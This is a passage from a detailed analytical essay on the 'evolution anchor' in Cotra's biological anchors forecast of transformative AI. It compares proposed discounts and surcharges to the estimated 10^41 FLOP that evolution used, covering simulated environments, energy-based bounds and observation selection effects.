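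Cotra treated the computation needed to run a model as the counterpart of energy consumption. She thought a transformative model might need one order of magnitude less computation because it could be somewhat less capable than a person, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than natural ones. She therefore estimated that the model would need 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain. In the neural network hypotheses, this tenfold increase adds about two orders of magnitude to the training requirement, because a larger model also needs more data. She compared training with manufacturing, where the gap between human and natural designs is larger, and this was one of her reasons for raising the lifetime anchor.

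People discussing the report online raised a serious objection to this step. The method works only if the gap between natural and artificial designs is roughly the same across fields, and a handful of examples is weak evidence for that. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the measure used, since the solar panel beats the leaf on one measure and does much worse on another. It is unclear which measure applies to AI. Someone could just as well compare the computation used to train a brain with that used to train a network, without considering the size of either.

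A constant gap would be easier to believe with an explanation. One possibility is that evolution and engineering are both so far from the best achievable designs that, in any field, the quality of their designs depends mainly on how much each has searched. If so, the gap should have been larger in 1950 or 2000 than it is today, and it should have shrunk at about the same pace for cameras as for solar panels. Until someone checks these predictions, a range of one to three orders of magnitude is better read as a summary of some examples than as a law that also covers brains.

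Even a well-supported ratio would say little about the discount, because it compares finished products and the discount is about the search that produced them. When Filan asked how nature could outdo creatures so much smarter than random variation, Cotra answered that a tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for a hundred years, while evolution had had billions of years. On that account, people came within a few orders of magnitude of the eye after a very short search. The gap in quality is a reason to expect artificial brains to be wasteful, and the speed with which people narrowed it is a reason to expect a large saving in the search. (The engineers did begin with brains that evolution had already built, so their century of work isn't the full cost.)

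### Five orders of magnitude after 2020

The model discounts the evolution anchor indirectly, by lowering its compute requirement after 2020. Cotra assumed that the anchor's requirement halves every two years and can fall by about five orders of magnitude in total, from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to 10^36 by 2100.

If the requirement halves every two years, it falls by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, it falls by 1.5 orders of magnitude by 2030, 3 by 2040 and 4.5 by 2050, and reaches the cap in about 2053. Cotra's actual curve is logistic, so progress starts out exponential and then levels off.

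The evolution anchor therefore implies that engineers will be about 100,000 times more efficient than natural selection by the end of the century. This is the closest Cotra comes to estimating how far human methods could eventually outperform evolution.

The evidence for these numbers is weak. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said that her estimate of algorithmic progress was probably worse than her other two estimates outside the anchors, which were for hardware prices and willingness to spend. She relied on a 2020 OpenAI study of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and an older report by Katja Grace on progress in six fields. The OpenAI researchers found that a 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than a 2012 model to reach the same performance, which means the computation needed halved every 16 months. At that rate, the evolution anchor's five orders of magnitude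 of algorithmic progress would take about 22 years instead of 33.

The cap has even less support. Cotra told Filan she "basically made up" the points at which progress would run out. Her one guiding principle was that hypotheses with low requirements must already be close to the best possible, so she gave them less room to improve. The evolution anchor got the most room because it starts from the least efficient methods. She added that the caps matter less than the rate of progress, since they take effect from about 2060 and would hardly change the probabilities before 2050.

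The starting year is a further problem. Filan asked whether someone building the model in 2050 would already have included the progress that Cotra was forecasting. Cotra agreed that the biological estimates are in a sense timeless. Someone could have made the basic argument about the brain in 1950 or 1960, centred the estimate in the same place and let algorithmic progress reduce it from then on. By 2020 the requirement would have been one, two or even three orders of magnitude lower than the one she used.

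Cotra answered that she had compared nature with the human technology of the time, when cameras were better than in 1960, and that her distributions were wide enough for a shift of ten years to make little difference. The first answer supports the hypotheses that depend on model size, but it does little for the evolution anchor, whose median isn't adjusted for the state of technology. If engineers had matched evolution in 2010 and then improved at her assumed rate, the correct discount for 2020 would be 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 3 if they had matched it in 2000. Her distribution is wide enough to cover errors of that size, but its median would still be wrong.

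### The genome anchor as a discount of 7.5

The genome anchor contains a much larger discount. Evolution searched among genomes rather than among all possible brains, and a genome is small even though it directs the growth of a large brain. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so Cotra gives the model 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the numbers that training sets. In the long horizon hypothesis, a model that runs on the same amount of computation has about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

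Cotra told Filan that this hypothesis is halfway between writing down a baby's learning algorithm and repeating all of evolution's work to find one. It assumes that researchers still have to find something as large as a genome, but can search for it about as efficiently as for ordinary machine learning models.

A simplified version of the calculation multiplies the computation the model uses each second, the time before it gets feedback and the number of times it needs feedback. Cotra took 10^16 FLOP/s for the first. For the second she used a range from one to 32 years, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, or a little over five years. With one round of feedback for each parameter:

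10^16 FLOP/s × 1.7 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 rounds = 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP

Her stated median is 3 × 10^33. A scaling rule from a worked example elsewhere in the report would require nearly thirty rounds per parameter and give about 4 × 10^34. She treated the scaling rule as uncertain, so a median between the two results is unsurprising.

The genome anchor's median of 3 × 10^33, or 10^33.5, is 7.5 orders of magnitude below evolution's total of 10^41, and this difference is the implicit discount. The genome anchor doesn't depend on evolution's total, so an error in either estimate would change the discount.

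The net saving of 7.5 orders of magnitude assumes a far bigger improvement in the search. If the average ancestor in Cotra's total lived for 10^7 seconds, or about four months, then 10^21 animals living at any one time for 10^16 seconds make 10^30 lives, which use 10^11 FLOP each. The genome anchor needs fewer than 10^9 simulated lives, but each involves running a model larger than a human brain for years, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. So the number of trials falls by 21 orders of magnitude and the compute per trial rises by 13, for a net saving of about 8. Whether 10^9 trials could be enough depends on whether gradient descent, or something like it, works on a genome-like model.

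Cotra had several doubts about genome-like models. Ordinary networks perform between one and a hundred operations per parameter at each step, while a genome-like model would perform millions. Designing one would require a much better understanding of how genes direct the growth of a brain, or an equally compact scheme that nobody had found. If researchers could have got good results from so few parameters, they would probably have done so already, since it would have saved a lot of computation. Even with the right design, they might not be able to train it with gradients.

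She also applied the hypothesis to mice, whose genome is about the same size as the human one. By her reasoning, a model with somewhat less computing power than a mouse brain should be able to learn how to pick up an unfamiliar video game in about an hour. If genome size determined the amount of training, training this model would have cost between two and three million dollars in 2020. Training an ordinary network of that capacity would have cost about $200 million. Researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways, but none had produced such a model by then. Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the low estimate.

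Cotra found another reading of the genome anchor more plausible. The network could be an ordinary one with a very large number of parameters, and the size of the genome would indicate only how much of its training needs feedback that comes after years of experience. Most of what it learned could then come from quick feedback. She was still somewhat sceptical of this version, and gave the genome anchor a weight of 10 percent, the same as the evolution anchor. Her model therefore gives a discount of 7.5 orders of magnitude the same weight as no discount.

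### The 2022 update

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* refers readers who rely on the draft to an update Cotra posted in 2022. In it, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had begun to picture a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research, and found it more plausible that training with quick feedback would be enough. Both changes favour the hypotheses with lower compute requirements. Neither depends on how engineers compare with natural selection, so neither is a reason to change her median deduction of zero.

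## Kokotajlo and later forecasters: a deduction of a few orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI, thinks engineers could probably get by with a millionth of the computation evolution used. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagines that a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind could then use 10^35 FLOP on a project like AlphaStar, instead of 10^23. He considers what AI developers would build by the end of 2020 and the probability that some of it would be transformative.

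The budget of 10^35 FLOP is six orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution total of 10^41. Kokotajlo took it from the rough median of Cotra's whole distribution for the training requirement, which he read off her chart with a ruler, and not from a study of natural selection. He intended his imaginary developers' chance of success to equal the chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough with 2020 methods, which Cotra would therefore put at about 50 percent.

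### Crystal Nights

Kokotajlo describes five projects that could use the budget:

- OmegaStar is a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on some 30,000 video games.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a giant language model whose copies work together in large organisations.
- Skunkworks is an automated search for better engineering designs, tested in detailed simulations.
- Neuromorph is a simulated brain based on a rough scan of a real one, with a search that fills in the missing details.
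- Crystal Nights, which takes its name from a short story, is a rerun of evolution.

Kokotajlo offers Crystal Nights for the case where ordinary neural networks lack some essential ingredient, however large they get. Developers would build a planet-sized virtual world with better physics than any video game and fill it with primitive creatures whose bodies and minds vary widely. The creatures might have virtual genomes and exchange parts of them through sexual reproduction. The simulation would then run for up to a billion simulated years.

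By Cotra's estimate, this would take 10^41 FLOP, so the project needs a discount of six orders of magnitude to fit a budget of 10^35 FLOP. That budget would run all the nervous systems in her calculation for only about 320 years. Spread over her full 10^16 seconds, it would run either 10^15 worms at a time, instead of 10^21, or about 10,000 human-sized brains.

Kokotajlo thinks such a large saving may be possible because "evolution is pretty dumb, after all". Several of his suggestions overlap with Shulman and Bostrom's list from 2012, such as helping a species out of a local optimum and stopping pointless contests (his example is the size of antlers). Others go further, because the designers of a virtual world can change the rules of biology:

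- The simulation could start with advanced creatures, such as land animals with large brains.
- Creatures could come back to life several times, or pass part of what their brains have learned to their offspring.
- Large brains could cost almost no energy, and no skull or birth canal would limit their size.
- Mutation could be faster, since experiments that are bad for an individual can be good for its species.
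- The landscape could contain monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle.

Kokotajlo gives a number only for the first of these. He says it is unclear how much computation a late start would save, but he considers "at least one or two orders of magnitude" plausible because Cotra's average ancestor has a brain the size of a worm's. Her calculation assigns the same amount of computation to every second of evolution, so a run of 60 million years instead of 600 million saves one order of magnitude. Saving two would take a run of 6 million years, starting at about the time when the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Someone would first have to design a creature as capable as the apes of that time, which is a large part of what the simulation is supposed to achieve.

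Replacing the worms with a population that has bigger brains saves computation only if the population shrinks by a larger factor than the computation per brain grows. By Cotra's figures, one human-sized brain uses as much computation as 10^11 worms.

Even if the late start saves two orders of magnitude, the other suggestions have to save four more, and Kokotajlo gives no figures for them. His example for selection on intelligence is dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than natural selection changed wolves. This shows that deliberate selection can be fast, but dog breeders mostly reshuffle variation that wolves already carried, while the simulation would have to produce abilities that no creature in it yet has. Faster mutation also has a limit, because beyond some rate it destroys useful traits faster than selection can preserve them.

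The savings have to close a gap of six orders of magnitude, but Kokotajlo does not add them up to show that they do. He writes that he is "a philosopher, not an evolutionary biologist", and expects that a team of experts would find more savings.

### How likely he thinks it is

Kokotajlo puts the probability that at least one project produces transformative AI at 90 percent. He would say 99 percent before allowing for disagreement with other people and for his own blind spots. These numbers cover all five projects and any others developers might think of, though people sometimes read them as his confidence in rerunning evolution.

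His confidence in Crystal Nights alone has to be inferred from a remark in the comments. There he ranks Neuromorph as the least likely of the five to succeed and still gives it more than a 50 percent chance, though he is "not at all confident in this". Crystal Nights must therefore be above 50 percent too. If Cotra's total is right, this implies a better-than-even chance that the discount is at least six orders of magnitude. Cotra's distribution, which has a median of zero, gives this a probability of 12 to 16 percent. The difference is partly due to her definition of the anchor, which assumes that engineers only roughly match natural selection.

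The discount affects when transformative AI arrives only if larger neural networks are not enough, because otherwise no one will need to rerun evolution in a project like Crystal Nights. But if ordinary networks fail, the missing ingredient may also be unusually hard to find by search. Kokotajlo comes close to making this point. He can imagine all five projects failing only if intelligence needs some special mental structure that can be found only by a blind search too large even for Crystal Nights. Someone could therefore believe that engineers would usually need six orders of magnitude less computation than evolution, and still expect a smaller saving in the cases where they had to rerun it.

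In the same discussion, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned a similar idea, Neuromorph. He replied to Kokotajlo that if it would work for human brains, a small version should already have worked for worms. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating one worm for a day takes about 3 × 10^13 FLOP. A search through 100 generations of 100 worms would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which Shah estimated would cost about three dollars. Yet as far as he knew, nobody had produced anything as impressive as a worm this way.

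Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than human brains, because their genes can specify each neuron and connection individually. The human genome is far too small for that, so most of the human brain must follow general rules. He guessed that the difference might be a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but conceded that a factor of a hundred would hardly affect Shah's argument. Neither had studied the research on worm simulation, so the exchange settled little, but it does show that a computation budget can be large enough in theory while nobody knows how to set up the search.

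An aerospace engineer raised a similar doubt about Crystal Nights, that ordinary physics simulations might be too unlike the real world to produce useful minds. Kokotajlo replied that the virtual world has to be complex in the right ways but need not be accurate, so its designers could choose physics that takes little computation and favours intelligence. He roughly calculated that simulating the surroundings would take less computation than simulating the neurons. If he is right, simulating the environment wouldn't cancel the saving, but the designers would still have to find out which kinds of complexity produce intelligence.

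Kokotajlo was surprised that the respondents to his poll agreed with him, but he later found a few people who put the chance below 80 percent. Joe Carlsmith, whose research on the brain's computation Cotra used, put it at about 65 percent with twelve orders of magnitude more computation than in 2020, and 25 percent with six orders more.

### The 2022 remark about six orders

Kokotajlo returned to the figure in 2022, in a reply to Sempere's complaint that Cotra's total leaves out the environment. He estimated how much computation an environment would need, then mentioned various ways to optimise an evolutionary simulation and said he "wouldn't be surprised if this shaves off 6 OOMs of cost".

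He gave no calculation, only a link to an earlier description of the optimisations, presumably the Crystal Nights list. The remark and the 2021 post are therefore best treated as a single opinion, since they share an author and a set of reasons. The number is also exactly the one required in Crystal Nights, which the post had calculated by subtracting one exponent from another. "I wouldn't be surprised" is weaker than a best guess, since a forecaster could say it of something they thought 30 percent likely.

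Later in the same exchange, Kokotajlo conceded that the environment might make the evolution anchor six orders of magnitude larger than Cotra estimated. Together, his two remarks allow a range of 10^35 to 10^47 FLOP. This didn't trouble him because he used the anchor only as a loose upper bound and didn't think anyone would ever get near it, so moving it six orders of magnitude in either direction would hardly change his forecast.

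### Hobbhahn lowers the weight instead

Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, also thinks engineers can beat evolution easily. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) leaves the anchor at 10^41 FLOP but cuts its weight from Cotra's 10 percent to 3 percent.

Hobbhahn gives two main reasons: gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and machine learning systems can take in a great deal of human knowledge, which lets them skip large parts of what evolution had to do. The second reason is missing from the earlier lists of savings. A language model learns from text that people have written, so it starts with the results of human intelligence. He does not quantify either advantage.

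He also gives a version of his forecast with the weights adjusted to allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out. The anchor has a weight of 5 percent in that version, but he advises readers to ignore the individual weights, so the increase doesn't mean he judged the evolutionary argument more favourably. His best-guess median for when someone could train transformative AI is 2036, compared with about 2052 in Cotra's report. The 3 percent weight can explain only part of the difference, because he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and a smaller model, and cut the genome anchor to 1 percent.

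His reasons could equally have supported a discount, since they concern how much less computation engineers need than evolution used. Cotra treats the evolution anchor as the hypothesis that the two amounts are roughly equal, so someone who believes engineers are far more efficient than natural selection should give it a lower probability. If the anchor is instead an estimate of what a well-run search would need, that person should keep its probability the same and lower the estimate.

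Write w for the anchor's weight and F(x) for the probability that x FLOP is enough if the anchor is right. The two changes look like this:

original contribution to the probability that x is enough: w × F(x)

after a discount of d: w × F(x × 10^d)

after a change of weight to v: v × F(x), with the difference w − v going to the other hypotheses

A discount moves the evolution anchor's share of the probability to a lower compute requirement, whereas a lower weight moves most of that share to the other hypotheses, whatever their requirements. The table shows the results if each of Cotra's hypotheses is a single point at its median. In the last row, the seven percentage points taken from the evolution anchor are divided among the other five hypotheses in proportion to their weights, which is simpler than what Hobbhahn did.

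| Version | 10^31 FLOP is enough | 10^35 is enough | 10^38 is enough | 10^41 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's weights, no discount | 25% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Discount of 6, weight still 10% | 25% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| No discount, weight cut to 3% | 27% | 71% | 87% | 90% |

The discount has the larger effect at 10^35, because it moves the whole of the anchor's 10 percent to that point. It does nothing at 10^31, where the lower weight helps a little. The lower weight also leaves a 3 percent chance that the requirement really is 10^41, while the discount removes that possibility. (In Cotra's actual model each hypothesis is a wide curve, so the changes would be smoother.)

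A forecaster who makes both changes for the same reason counts that reason twice. If the efficiency of gradient descent justifies a discount of six orders of magnitude, the discounted anchor already reflects that efficiency, so it is not a further reason to doubt the anchor.

Commenters on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum post about David Roodman's review of Cotra's report, disagreed about a related mistake. Roodman had proposed combining the anchors under the restriction that they agree. Two commenters objected that the anchors are conflicting hypotheses, and that this method would make sense only if they were separate sources of information about the same requirement. The objection seems right, and it applies to discounts too. Lowering the evolution anchor to 10^35 brings it close to the medium horizon hypothesis, but that closeness isn't evidence for either one if the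 forecaster chose the discount to reach that number.

### Forecasts that start from the requirement

Later forecasters have had less need for an estimate of evolution's total computation. Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimates how quickly AI could take over the economy's work. Ahuja and Schmidt list it among the models that Cotra's report influenced. In its online version, users can enter the training requirement themselves, basing it on evolution, one of the other anchors or a hunch.

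Kokotajlo used the online version to work out what Carlsmith's two probabilities implied. Carlsmith had given 25 percent for six extra orders of magnitude and 65 percent for twelve, so Kokotajlo guessed that Carlsmith would reach 50 percent at about ten. That is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, for which the model put the "singularity" at about 2033. Carlsmith's probabilities were about how far the methods of 2020 would go with more computation, so although this requirement is 7.5 orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution total, the difference is not a discount that Carlsmith applied to evolution.

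In one discussion, Kokotajlo said he sees his later work on short timelines as building on Cotra's, though another participant thought his models obviously don't. He also recalled adjusting every parameter in her spreadsheet to match his own views and getting a median of around 2030. Because he adjusted them all, that date doesn't show how much he discounts evolution in particular.

Ahuja and Schmidt explain the change of emphasis. By 2023 they considered Cotra's report less informative than two years earlier, because forecasters had seen AI capabilities grow and could extrapolate from current trends instead of relying on a naive prior. In a December 2023 update to his post, Hobbhahn revised his median to 2030 or earlier and said most of his disagreements with Cotra had grown stronger.

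Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that Cotra's forecast of the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and that most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A requirement near 10^41 FLOP could not be met by those dates without enormous algorithmic progress. The evolution total therefore matters mainly to people who doubt that current methods will work, and they also have the most reason to want a well-founded discount.

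### The figures side by side

The table lists the deductions proposed so far and the estimates that deduct nothing from the total. Two entries, the genome anchor and Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound, rest on calculations, but neither calculation measures how much more efficient engineers are than natural selection. The other figures are guesses, or conclusions from arguments that give no numbers for most of the savings.

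| Author and year | Total used (FLOP) | Discount | Resulting requirement (FLOP) | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2012 | 10^38.5 to 10^51.5, converted from a rate | "5 or 10 or 25" | None stated | Guess, offered as an illustration |
| Cotra, 2020, evolution anchor | 10^41 | 0 at the median | 10^41 | Guess that savings and omissions cancel |
| Cotra, 2020, the same anchor by 2100 | 10^41 | 5, as later algorithmic progress | 10^36 | Guess |
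| Cotra, 2020, genome anchor | None; compared here with 10^41 | 7.5, implied | 3 × 10^33 | Calculation from genome size |
| Kokotajlo, 2021, Crystal Nights | 10^41 | 6, needed to fit the budget | 10^35 | Argument, with a number for one saving |
| Kokotajlo, 2022, reply to Sempere | About 10^41 | 6, as a possibility | 10^35, implied | Guess |
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | 10^41 | 0, but weight cut from 10% to 3% | 10^41 | Argument |
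| Shulman, 2023 | None stated | "Orders of magnitude", number not given | None stated | Argument |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023 | 2 × 10^40, as an upper bound | 0 | 2 × 10^40 | Calculation from energy use |

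## The case for raising the total instead

Several critics think Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP is too low, because nervous systems did only part of the work that produced human intelligence. Animals also needed a world to live in, bodies to act with and perhaps a great deal of luck. If engineers would have to provide these things too, the total needs a surcharge. With s for the surcharge and d for the saving, both in orders of magnitude:

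requirement = evolution total × 10^(s − d)

Cotra's median of zero assumes that s and d roughly cancel, but she never estimated s. Her critics' values for s range from almost zero to 19.

### The world the animals lived in

Sempere objects that simulating the neurons of every animal would not be enough. Neurons respond to stimuli, so the simulation has to compute the stimuli as well. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can't be run without keeping track of the board. Tracking a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating an animal's surroundings means simulating weather, food, predators and every other creature it meets.

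Jennifer Lin makes a similar argument in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022). According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she thinks a rerun of evolution would need three things besides neurons: a complex environment, a way to connect brains to it (such as simulated sense organs and limbs), and a range of possible brain designs as broad as the one evolution explored. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin doesn't expect the environment to be a technical obstacle, but she thinks it could take a significant fraction of the computation. Even if it took nine tenths of all the computation, the total would rise by only one order of magnitude.

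Cotra considered the computation needed for environments in a separate part of her report. Text, images and video need a negligible amount compared with a large model, and she thought game-playing programs used roughly as much as the games they played. On that basis, the environment would at most double the total, adding 0.3 orders of magnitude. Readers objected that this estimate is reasonable for AI systems trained as they are today but harder to justify for a rerun of evolution.

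Sempere suggested a comparison with the computer game Minecraft, which runs on a home computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. For a planet with a realistic atmosphere, he suggested a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt used his idea to calculate totals for Minecraft and for an older atmospheric simulation on Japan's Earth Simulator, which had a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, the home computer would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the Earth Simulator 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is four trillionths of her total.

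Even so, the atmospheric figure is about 90 times too high. The Earth Simulator took 1,518 seconds and about 4 × 10^16 operations to simulate a day of weather. That is less than 5 × 10^11 operations per simulated second, about as many as Minecraft needs. With Sempere's much faster weather computer, the total would be 6 × 10^32 FLOP, still far too little to matter.

These numbers don't resolve Sempere's objection, though, because neither simulation models an environment suitable for the worms in Cotra's calculation. A global weather model divides the air into blocks many kilometres wide, which is far too coarse for a worm's surroundings. A home computer running Minecraft simulates the surroundings of only one player, while Cotra's calculation has 10^21 worms alive at once.

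### A graphics card for every worm

Kokotajlo approached the problem from the other end in his 2022 reply to Sempere, by asking how good an environment could be before anyone noticed the cost. Cotra's animals use 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, so another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would be a rounding error. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres, which leaves:

4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10^14 m² ≈ 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre

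A square ten metres on each side would get 10^12 FLOP/s, which he estimated was roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card. He thought this was probably enough, and certainly enough for very detailed physics. Engineers could also use a smaller planet with more habitable land, or put most of the computation where the animals are.

A graphics card for every hundred square metres sounds generous until one counts the worms. If 10^21 nematodes were spread evenly over the Earth, each square would contain 200 million of them, and each worm's share of the card would be about 5,000 operations a second. That could hardly reproduce the chemistry of the soil around a single worm. Kokotajlo calculated that giving every nematode its own card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would add about seven orders of magnitude, which raises the total to 10^48 FLOP. (With the faster card he had allowed for each square, it would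 be eight.)

He didn't think worms mattered that much, and preferred to give each human-sized creature a graphics card. With ten billion such creatures, each would get about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

How much computation the surroundings add therefore depends on which animals the simulation has to include. By Cotra's figures, a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, so simulating a person's surroundings on a good graphics card adds less computation than the brain uses. A worm's nervous system performs only 10^4 FLOP/s, so a card performs ten million times as much. It would be inconsistent to count worms' neurons but ignore their surroundings because worms don't matter. If worms don't matter, engineers can leave them out altogether, which lowers the total. Adding seven orders of magnitude is right only if the lives of worms contributed to human intelligence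 and each worm needs detailed surroundings of its own. I doubt the second condition holds for every worm in every second of 600 million years.

Sempere had other doubts about dividing the world into squares. Animals, water and air cross the boundaries, and a program that simulates only the occupied areas in detail still has to keep the rest of the world consistent. Because creatures constantly affect one another, the work is also harder to split between processors, so the run might take a very long time. Kokotajlo replied that the length of the run doesn't affect whether that much computation would be enough. Sempere answered that the total then can't be used to predict dates, because people might be able to afford the computation long before they could finish running it.

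Another commenter's objection has a larger effect on the numbers. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress comes from machine learning, and environment simulations may not improve as fast. Suppose simulating the environment always takes 4 × 10^40 FLOP, while the rest of the requirement falls from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to 10^36 by 2100, as Cotra assumed. The environment then raises the total by only 0.15 orders of magnitude in 2020, but by 4.6 in 2100, when it accounts for nearly all the computation.

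Some discounts would also reduce the computation needed to simulate the environment. If a better search needs fewer or shorter lives, it also needs less simulation of their surroundings. A simpler model of the neuron would not reduce the computation spent on the environment.

### Down to the atoms

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose thinks that counting neurons is a mistake from the start. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* contrasts evolution with a child's learning. As a child learns, activity in the brain improves the brain itself. Over evolutionary time the thing that improves is DNA, and an animal's brain affects the DNA of later generations only by helping the animal to survive and breed. Hearts and stomachs do that too. Meandering Moose therefore proposes simulating evolution at the level of molecules, and assumes one operation per atom per second:

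10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, which don't follow from these inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt corrected the result to 10^60 and attributed the difference to a typo. The corrected figure is 19 orders of magnitude above Cotra's total.

The estimate is still very rough. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary and doubt that every atom in every person was relevant to intelligence. They also think one operation per atom per second is far too low, because atoms interact, so the computation grows faster than the number of atoms. Molecular simulations typically advance about a femtosecond at a time, or 10^15 steps for each simulated second, which alone would raise the total to 10^75 FLOP.

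Meandering Moose is right that selection acts on DNA through the whole animal, but that doesn't mean engineers must simulate atoms. Selection depends on which animals leave offspring, and a much coarser simulation might predict that well enough. The weaker argument that a total covering only neurons leaves out some computation is harder to dismiss, because living things also solve difficult problems without neurons, as immune systems do. Nobody in this debate has estimated how much that computation would add.

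Meandering Moose sees little reason to think AI developers will ever need 10^60 FLOP, since they can learn from human brains, and mainly wants forecasters to be less certain about dates.

The table compares the proposed environments. In each row except the last, the new total is the environment plus Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for neurons.

| Environment | FLOP per simulated second | FLOP over 10^16 seconds | Surcharge (orders of magnitude) |
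|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft on one computer | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | Negligible |
| Earth Simulator at peak speed | 4.1 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 | Negligible |
| Sempere's weather supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 | Negligible |
| Kokotajlo's budget for the Earth's surface | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^40 | 0.15 |
| A graphics card for every nematode | 10^32 | 10^48 | 7 |
| Every atom, at one operation per second | 10^44 | 10^60 | 19 |

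Sempere proposed narrowing this range by finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve and estimating what it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours on the problem and made little progress. They considered simulating only the detail that the sharpest senses of any human ancestor could detect, but that would leave out microbes, which shaped human evolution without being visible. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and organisms, and therefore fewer mutations. They also saw that success would defeat the purpose, because the evolution anchor's appeal is that evolution actually happened, and a minimal world is only a guess about what might have worked.

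### What the Earth's energy allows

Erdil's upper bound avoids the question of detail by starting from energy. Ahuja and Schmidt describe his steps. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, the Landauer limit is 3 × 10^−23 joules per bit, so this energy could erase about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then makes four corrections:

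| Reason for the correction | Orders of magnitude removed |
|---|---|
| One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy goes to things other than evolution | 2 to 3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which raises the limit a hundredfold | 2 |

The corrections add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil's result of 10^36 FLOP a year corresponds to removing 11 orders of magnitude, and gives a total of 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range of corrections would give a total between 10^43 and 10^46 FLOP.

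Ahuja and Schmidt got their tighter bounds, 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, by using the efficiency of a human body and a human brain instead of the Landauer limit. They reasoned that a person gets more computation out of a joule than the Earth as a whole does, because the Earth reflects about 23 percent of sunlight into space and its atmosphere absorbs another 29 percent.

The change of method can't account for such a large drop. A person uses about 100 watts, and at 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, that is 10^−13 joules per FLOP. This is 7.5 orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin, and Erdil's first two corrections had already allowed 6 to 8 for the same gap. Applying the human rate to the Earth's whole energy budget for a billion years gives:

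4 × 10^33 joules ÷ 10^−13 joules per FLOP = 4 × 10^46 FLOP

Removing another two or three orders of magnitude for energy that evolution didn't use, as Erdil did, leaves roughly 10^44. Reaching 2 × 10^40 requires counting only about one joule in every 2.4 million. Ahuja and Schmidt's spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the "energy in the system" by the energy per FLOP, so they presumably entered much less energy than their description suggests. A tiny share is plausible, because plants capture only a small part of the sunlight and animals get only a small part of that. But most of the improvement on Erdil's bound then comes from that share, and their description of the method doesn't explain it.

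The new bounds also scale in proportion to the estimate of the brain's speed, and Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates in Carlsmith's research range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The bounds are too uncertain to show that Cotra's 10^41 is too high.

Even a precise energy bound would limit only the computation that living things performed. That includes the work of neurons and probably some other processing, such as that of immune systems. The bound would not limit the computation needed to simulate living things, because simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself. A breaking wave, for example, doesn't compute the path of each drop, but a simulation of it might have to. So Erdil's 10^45 doesn't contradict the atom-level figure of 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same distinction in their text, although their summary table lists Erdil's figure as an estimate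 for simulating the whole Earth.

If Cotra's mistake was to leave out computation that organisms did without neurons, Erdil's energy bound still limits the upward correction to about four orders of magnitude.

### How lucky was the Earth?

All these estimates assume that repeating the Earth's history would produce intelligence again, but it might not. Evolution may have run on an enormous number of planets and failed on nearly all of them, and only the successful planets would contain anyone to ask about it. This is the observation selection effect. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* discusses an example from asteroid research. If humans could evolve only after ten million years without an impact, they would always find such a quiet period in their past, however often asteroids usually strike. Thomas argues that such effects are essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. The evolution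 anchor raises a different concern, which is whether one planet's computation would normally be enough to produce intelligence.

If a planet like the Earth had a probability p of producing intelligence, engineers who simply repeated its history would need about 1/p attempts. The smaller p is, the more computation they would need, with no upper limit.

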